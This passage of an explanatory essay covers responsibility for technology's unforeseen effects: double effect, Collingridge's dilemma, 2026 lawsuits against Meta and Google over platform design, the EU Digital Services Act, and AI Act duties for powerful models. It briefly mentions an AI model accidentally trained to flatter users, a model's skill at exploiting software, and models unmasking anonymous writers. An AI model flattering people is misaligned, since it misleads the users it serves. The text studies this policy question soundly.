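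Some responsibility gaps may not matter. The philosopher Peter Königs accepts that autonomous robots create them but denies that they have to be a problem. Champagne (2025), in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that nobody who understands the two words could be indifferent to a responsibility gap. This conclusion is too hasty. When a storm blows down a tree, nobody is to blame, but insurance can pay for the damage and the council can inspect other trees. Similarly, people harmed by an unpredictable system may need compensation and a repair more than they need someone to blame.

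Responsibility can also take forms other than blame. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) reviews several proposals, including Goetze's idea of vicarious responsibility, which resembles a parent's duty to apologise when a child breaks a neighbour's window. It cites Noh's finding that ordinary people divide responsibility between humans and AI systems. This is evidence of how people assign responsibility, but it doesn't show that a machine can deserve any.

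### Foreseeing an effect and intending it

Someone intends an effect if it is their goal or a means to their goal. They merely foresee it if they expect it but don't need it. One test is whether their plan would have failed without the effect.

Suppose one company ranks posts by how many comments they are likely to get, knowing that some of the comments will be angry. Friendly comments would serve it just as well, so it foresees the anger but does not intend it. A second company finds that anger produces comments and promotes angry posts for that reason, so it intends the anger as a means of getting comments. Many people would judge the second company more harshly, although users might see exactly the same posts on both services.

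A foreseen harm is not justified merely because no one intended it. Even under the doctrine of double effect, which makes side effects easier to justify than intended harms, the good that someone is trying to do has to be important enough to outweigh the harm. For example, getting people to post a few more comments a day would hardly justify making neighbours hate each other.

A company that learns about an effect and carries on does not necessarily intend it, and may still wish it would go away. But its executives can no longer say they did not know, and if they can change the system, they are now choosing to accept the harm. Thompson argues that people who have the knowledge and power to fix a harmful arrangement but fail to do so may be responsible even for very large harms.

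Evidence can be weak, and a company that reacted to every alarming result would make many pointless changes. But a weak result still obliges the company to find out more, and an executive who refuses to pay for a better study can't reasonably use the lack of one as an excuse.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The social control of technology*, Collingridge (1980) described the dilemma of control. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but its makers know too little about its effects to justify changing it. Once the effects are clear, people have come to depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, changing a new feed might take only a few lines of code, but after ten years, newspapers, advertisers and political parties will have adapted to it.

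Collingridge did not think better forecasts would solve the problem. According to Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he wanted decision-makers to keep alternatives available, prefer technologies whose mistakes are cheap to correct, and keep looking for errors. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its new feed will turn out to be harmful. Replacing the feed later would cost $50 million. If the company spends $3 million now on keeping an alternative ready, replacing the feed would cost only $5 million. Its expected costs, in millions of dollars, are:

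$$\text{no alternative: } 0.10 \times 50 = 5.0 \qquad \text{alternative ready: } 3 + 0.10 \times 5 = 3.5$$

The alternative is worth paying for if the chance of harm is above about 7%. The company can't know the true chance, but it would have to be very confident that the feed was harmless to justify not paying. The calculation also leaves out the harm to users while they wait for a replacement.

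O'Reilly, Strauss and colleagues (2024), in *To Better Forecast AI, We Need to Learn Where Its Money Is Pointing*, object that some harms are predictable because they follow from how a company makes money. They found that Amazon shoppers still tended to click on the top results, even when these were paid advertisements and no longer the best products. On average, the most-clicked advertised products were 17% more expensive and ranked 33% lower by Amazon's own algorithms. Amazon said the research misrepresented limited data. Brin and Page warned of advertising's conflict of interest before Google sold any advertisements, which supports the general point. But incentives are more useful for predicting a company's aims than its future capabilities, and they would not have helped anyone predict that film ratings could identify Netflix's customers.

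Van de Poel (2023), in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, distinguishes three causes of unintended effects: carelessness, unavoidable ignorance, and indeterminacy, where the outcome depends on things that haven't happened yet. Careful design can address only the first, so he wants developers to monitor how AI systems change, keep earlier versions and be able to return to them.

Restoring an old version won't always undo the harm, as van de Poel acknowledges. X could bring back last year's algorithm, but in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, switching the algorithm off did not reverse people's opinions. AOL could not recall its search log after people had copied it, and a developer can't recall a model's published weights. When a step is irreversible, builders have a stronger duty to look for its effects beforehand, perhaps by releasing the system to a small group.

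### One feed company at three dates

Suppose a company called Lantern launches a feed for neighbourhood news and ranks posts by how many comments they are likely to get, because it wants neighbours to talk to each other. Two years later, an engineer compares the feed with a chronological one in a randomised test and finds that the ranking makes people more hostile to neighbours with different politics. A larger test confirms this. The chief executive keeps the ranking for another year because removing it would reduce comments by 10%.

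| Party | Launch | First internal evidence | Continued use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | At fault only if she skipped reasonable tests | Must report the result and help check it | Less to blame if she objected and couldn't change the feed |
| Executive | Responsible for the choice of target and for whether anyone looks for side effects | Must pay for a better test and prepare an alternative | Most to blame, having both knowledge and control |
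| Advertiser | Not to blame | Not to blame if Lantern keeps the result secret | Partly to blame if it learns of the harm and keeps paying |
| Regulator | Should make sure that somebody monitors large feeds | Not to blame for missing a secret result, unless it neglected to ask | To blame if it knows, has the power to act and does nothing |

The engineer could say that if she refused to maintain the ranking, Lantern would hire someone who would. Thompson's answer to this excuse applies to her, but she is less to blame than the executive because she doesn't have the authority to switch the ranking off. She would be much more to blame if she hid the result to protect her bonus, since she would be the reason the executive didn't know about it.

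The executive might say that 10% fewer comments could mean job losses. That could justify taking a few weeks to look for a ranking that keeps the comments and reduces the hostility. After a year, it is a poor excuse for keeping the current ranking, especially if nobody has looked for a better one.

An advertiser that supplies one ten-thousandth of Lantern's revenue can say that leaving would change nothing. Blame may be the wrong response to such a small contribution. Buddeberg (2026) draws on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young to discuss shared responsibility for the use of AI. Young thought that people who contribute to an unjust system share a duty to help change it, even if they are not to blame for it. Lantern's advertisers could meet this duty by jointly asking for an independent test.

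The regulator has the least control over the feed at launch and often the least information. But it may be the only party that can require every competitor to make the same change, so that Lantern doesn't lose users by acting alone. It can't do this well if its officials hope to work for Lantern later.

These judgements also depend on the year of the launch. In 2006, Lantern's staff could have said that nobody had tested what such a feed does to its users. Researchers have since published experiments showing that ranking for engagement can promote hostile posts, so staff launching the feed in 2026 could not say this and would have had to test for the effect first.

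## How have courts and regulators assigned responsibility?

US courts have mostly held platforms responsible for how they built their services and for what they told the public, because a federal law protects them from claims about what their users post. In March 2026, juries in Los Angeles and New Mexico found against Meta on these grounds. The European Union instead requires the largest platforms to look for harmful effects themselves, and has a similar rule for the most powerful AI models.

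### Negligence, warnings and defects

A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and so harms someone it had a duty to protect. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand, deciding who should pay for a barge that had broken loose, proposed a rule of thumb. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if:

$$B < P \times L$$

*B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it, and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose a platform has five million teenage users, and one of its features causes $50,000 of harm to one in 10,000 of them. The expected loss is $25 million, so the platform should pay for a $10 million fix. If a reasonable company would have estimated the risk at one in 100,000, the expected loss would have been $2.5 million, and skipping the fix would have been reasonable. Juries rarely do this calculation, but it shows why plaintiffs' lawyers look for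 internal research, since a warning from staff raises the probability that the company should have been using.

A company can also be liable for failing to warn people about a danger that it knew or should have known about and that they were unlikely to notice. A claim for defective design concerns the product more than the company's conduct. In California, a design can be defective because its risks outweigh its benefits, even if the maker was careful. A design claim could in principle cover a harm that a careful company missed, whereas negligence does not cover harms that nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

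The main obstacle to suing a platform in the United States is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. It bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. It also protects a platform's moderation decisions, as R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech* explains.

Suppose a teenager stays up until 3 a.m. watching videos about dieting. If she sues because the videos made her ill, the platform can rely on Section 230, because other people made the videos. Her lawyers have a chance of getting the case to a jury if she sues instead over two features the company built, the automatic playback of each new video and the notifications it sent her all night.

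### The Los Angeles verdict

The first case of this kind to reach a jury concerned a 20-year-old Californian called K.G.M. in court papers. She said she began using YouTube at six and Instagram a few years later, and that she developed depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance. According to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026), her lawyers called the apps a "digital casino" and blamed infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters. Snapchat and TikTok settled with her before the trial.

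On 25 March 2026 the jury found that Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, had been negligent in designing the apps and had failed to warn of their dangers. It awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensation and another $3 million to punish the companies. Meta's share of the total was $4.2 million (70%) and Google's was $1.8 million (30%). Because the jury decided claims of negligence, K.G.M.'s lawyers had to show both that the apps were dangerous and that the companies had been careless. Michigan Public, however, describes the verdict as treating the apps as defective products.

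Much of the evidence of carelessness came from Meta's own files. One document read: "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." According to another, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep coming back to Instagram as to competing apps, although the minimum age was 13. These documents are good evidence that Meta wanted very young users and knew it had them, but weaker evidence that it knew the app would harm them.

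Meta temporarily banned beauty filters but later lifted the ban, although some of its staff warned that the filters could hurt teenage girls. Reuters' *Meta, Google lose California case over social media harm to kids* (2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg telling the jury that the evidence "wasn't clear enough to support limiting people's expression". Even if that was a fair reason to allow the filters, it is a poor reason not to warn people about them, since a warning doesn't limit anyone's expression.

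The companies also disputed the cause of K.G.M.'s illness. They pointed to medical records that suggested emotional and physical abuse at home, and noted that her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor. Meta said nobody could link teenagers' mental health to a single app. YouTube said she had barely used it and that it was a streaming service, not a social network.

The jury had to decide whether the design of the apps was a "substantial factor" in her harm, and a difficult childhood could also have been one. No one can know how she would have fared without Instagram, so the verdict is little evidence of how often the app harms other teenagers.

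### Separating design from content

In November 2025, Judge Carolyn Kuhl had let the case go to trial after rejecting the companies' defences under Section 230 and the First Amendment, which protects free speech. *California State Court Jury Find Meta and Google Liable for Teen Addiction* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026) reports her reasoning that K.G.M. had evidence of harm from the design features, independent of anything other users posted. The resulting jury instruction, quoted by the think tank AEI, allowed jurors to hold the companies liable only for harm from a feature or activity that was "part of the design or operation of" the platforms.

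After the verdict, Meta argued that K.G.M.'s addiction came from things other users had supplied, such as messages, likes and photos, according to the law firm Hollingsworth LLP. The argument has some merit, because infinite scroll can only be harmful in combination with content.

Judge Kuhl ruled in June 2026 that the harm did not depend on the content users watched. For example, a user who watched cookery videos all night would lose as much sleep as one who watched car crashes. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* quotes her finding that YouTube's features could maximise engagement to the point of addiction "regardless of the particular content".

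Design claims work well for autoplay and notifications, but less well for a feed algorithm, whose whole function is to choose content. They also suit a harm such as lost sleep much better than a change in political opinion. Someone who sued X because its algorithm had changed their opinions would have to say which posts had changed them, and other people wrote those posts.

### New Mexico's three judgments

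The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had sued under a consumer protection law, accusing Meta of misleading people about how safe its platforms were for children. His office had created a profile for a fictional 13-year-old girl, which he said soon attracted sexual content and approaches from adults. The state had to prove that Meta had misled the public, but not that Instagram had made a particular child ill. Section 230 is less of an obstacle in such a case because the claim concerns Meta's own statements.

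This kind of law works well against a company that knows about a danger and denies it, but less well against one that says nothing. It could even discourage internal research, because the findings can make a company's reassuring statements look like lies.

In a second phase of the case, without a jury, the court considered whether Meta had created a public nuisance. States have traditionally used this claim against people who block roads or pollute rivers. Meta argued that it had not interfered with any public right, such as access to clean air or water. In August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance, comparing its platforms' effects on families, schools and hospitals to factory smoke. KSL's *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico for teen mental health* reports that he ordered the company to pay for a mental health fund and to follow a five-year decree that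 includes monthly limits on teenagers' use and restrictions on notifications.

Although the judge had found widespread harm, he did not order Meta to change its algorithms. He thought that doing so could conflict with Section 230 and the First Amendment, according to The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026), which relied on a CNBC report.

New Mexico also won a much larger judgment in a separate case about Cambridge Analytica. In *No corporation is too powerful*, Hendricks (2026) reports that the judge cited 26 deceptive statements over more than 11 years and found that Facebook continued to make its promises after employees warned that it could not keep them. Facebook had said it would tell users when apps misused their data, but it did so for two apps out of thousands.

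The jury counted about 43.9 million violations, each of which carried a penalty of up to $5,000:

$$43.9 \text{ million} \times \$5{,}000 \approx \$219.5 \text{ billion}$$

In October the judge cut this to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. Meta argued that the state had never shown that anybody in New Mexico saw the statements, relied on them or was harmed by them. The company said it was confident of winning on appeal (Schuettler, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*).

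The court penalized Facebook over its promises about people's data, and the penalty would have been the same if Cambridge Analytica's personality models had been useless. The size of the penalty therefore doesn't show how much influence the firm had, which nobody has measured.

### Appeals and settlements

Meta appealed the Los Angeles verdict in July 2026, and ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reported YouTube's appeal a few days later. The appeals courts could still decide Kuhl was wrong about Section 230, which would weaken thousands of similar lawsuits.

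By early November, no second case of this kind had produced a verdict in Los Angeles. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reported that the next two plaintiffs the court had chosen for trial settled or dropped their claims. The first school district due for trial settled with all the companies. At the end of October, jury selection began in a trial involving two more teenagers. TikTok and YouTube had already settled with both, and Meta settled with the second that week. Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reported that Snap did the same the following Monday.

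The largest settlement came from a federal trial in Oakland, California, that began on 18 August. Eight days later Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion over ten years to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. A separate agreement with Texas brought the total to about $18 billion. Meta will withhold about $5.3 billion of the multistate payment unless Google and TikTok make similar changes and contribute similar sums (Calvert, 2026, *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General Over Alleged Harms*).

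Under the settlement described in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m. Meta must also hide like counts from them, ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery and offer a feed that isn't personalised. Judging by the 2020 experiment with chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram, this feed may reduce overuse more than political influence.

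Meta must also pay for an independent auditor who can report concerns to the attorneys general. This may be the most useful term for dealing with effects nobody has noticed yet, because most of the others address features the states already knew about. The Center for Digital Democracy, a campaign group, complains that the settlement removes like counts without removing the reason Meta built them. It calculates that $1.7 billion a year is roughly ten days of Meta's profit. Calvert reports the opposite worry, that states have obtained some changes through settlement that the First Amendment would have stopped them from imposing by law.

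### Recommendations in court

A design claim can avoid the question of whether a platform is responsible for what it recommends. Two earlier cases addressed that question, with different results.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man who died in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding terrorism. They argued that the companies knew the group used their services and that the companies' algorithms recommended its posts. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim, holding that aiding an attack requires conscious and culpable participation. It described the algorithms as "agnostic" about content because they matched any post with any user likely to view it. On the same day, in *Gonzalez v. Google*, the court declined to decide whether Section 230 protects recommendations.

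*Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old who died after attempting a "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. TikTok had recommended a video of it on her For You page. A federal appeals court in Philadelphia ruled that Section 230 did not bar claims about the recommendation, because choosing and promoting videos was TikTok's own expression. The judges suggested the result might have been different if she had found the video by searching.

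These rulings are compatible. *Taamneh* was about how much a company must know and do to count as an accomplice, while *Anderson* was about whether a lawsuit could go ahead at all. A company that treats terrorist posts like any others may not be helping terrorists in the legal sense, but it could still be careless in recommending choking videos to children.

*Anderson* conflicts with Kuhl's reasoning. According to LexBlog, the Los Angeles court held that endless scroll and similar features are unlike a publisher's decisions about what to include in a collection. In *Anderson*, choosing what to show was what made TikTok responsible. The Philadelphia judges in that case relied on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated some curated feeds as protected speech. If a feed is the company's own speech, the company loses the protection of Section 230 but can argue that the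 First Amendment protects the feed.

The Supreme Court left open in *Moody* whether the First Amendment protects algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour. Many engagement-based feeds come close to that description. To keep this protection, a company might have to argue that its feed expresses the company's own views, after years of saying that the feed simply gives people what they want.

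*Anderson* binds federal courts in only a few states. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), another federal appeals court held that Section 230 did protect Facebook's algorithm, in a case about a man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston, South Carolina.

### The EU's duty to look for effects

All these lawsuits began after someone was harmed, but the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires platforms to look for risks earlier. Its strictest rules apply to "very large" platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

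Article 34 requires these companies to assess the risks that come from the design, functioning or use of their services. They must do so at least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Apart from the spread of illegal content, the risks consist of "actual or foreseeable negative effects" in broad areas, including:

- fundamental rights, such as privacy
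- elections and public debate
- public health, children and people's mental well-being

Article 35 requires companies to take reasonable measures to reduce the risks. These measures can include testing and changing a recommender system. An outside auditor checks each company's compliance every year. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue, which for Meta would be more than $12 billion.

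This list covers effects instead of technical features, so it can apply to a capability that nobody has thought of. If Facebook introduced a new button today and the clicks turned out to reveal people's sexuality, Article 34 would apply because the button affected their privacy. The word "foreseeable" still matters, because a company can't assess an effect that nobody could have expected. Once someone had found the effect, the company would have to include it in its next assessment. The company also does the assessment itself, so if it wants to find nothing, it can choose questions that are unlikely to reveal problems.

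The Commission has used these rules against designs that encourage overuse. In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain without first submitting a risk assessment. The app had a rewards scheme that gave people points for tasks such as watching videos. The Commission opened proceedings within weeks, and that August TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw the scheme from the EU. The Commission acted early, when the feature was still easy to remove.

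The case against TikTok's main app has been slower. The Commission opened an investigation in February 2024 and took two years to reach a preliminary finding that the app's addictive design broke the law. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalised recommender, and said TikTok had not properly assessed how they could harm users. TikTok can reply or offer changes before the Commission makes a final decision. The features were much the same as those in K.G.M.'s case, but the Commission did not have to prove that they had harmed a particular person.

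### Rules for AI models

The EU AI Act of 2024 imposes a similar duty on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to pose this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, then assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The act defines systemic risk to include actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

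A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, lets developers show that they comply. It lists four risks developers must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Claude Mythos Preview's skill at exploiting software clearly falls under cyberattacks, while the flattery that OpenAI accidentally trained into GPT-4o fits the list less obviously.

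Under the code, developers should also identify other systemic risks and run open-ended tests that could reveal unexpected behaviour or emergent properties. It is one of the few rules that explicitly direct companies to look for capabilities nobody has named. The code can't specify how much searching is enough, so a developer could comply with a short, unimaginative search.

At the federal level, the United States has relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leading companies signed a set of them called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January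 2027.

The companies therefore have to choose their auditors a month before the deadline for the standards. An auditor who only checks whether a company has run a fixed set of tests will miss anything those tests don't cover, so auditors are more likely to catch such things if they can ask for new tests and talk to staff who noticed odd results.

The rules differ in how far they could reach a capability that was on nobody's list:

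| Rule | Could it reach an unlisted capability? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Yes, if the general kind of harm was foreseeable | Someone must suffer harm and prove the cause |
| New Mexico's consumer protection law | Only if the company misled people about it | A company that says nothing may be safe |
| Public nuisance | Yes | The harm must already affect the community |
| States' settlement with Meta | Mostly no, except through the auditor | Covers two platforms for ten years |
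| Digital Services Act | Yes, through its effects on rights, elections or health | Covers only very large services, which assess themselves |
| EU AI Act and code | Yes, if the risk is systemic | Covers only the most powerful models |
| White House accord | Depends on standards due in January 2027 | Voluntary |

Language models' ability to identify anonymous writers is a useful test case because it is not one of the code's four named risks. Under the AI Act, a developer should still consider it as a threat to privacy, but could argue that exposing a few hundred people is not a systemic risk. If a stalker found one of those people, she could sue the developer for negligence. Researchers have published enough since 2023 to make the danger foreseeable, but she would have to prove that the stalker used that company's model and could not easily have found her without it.
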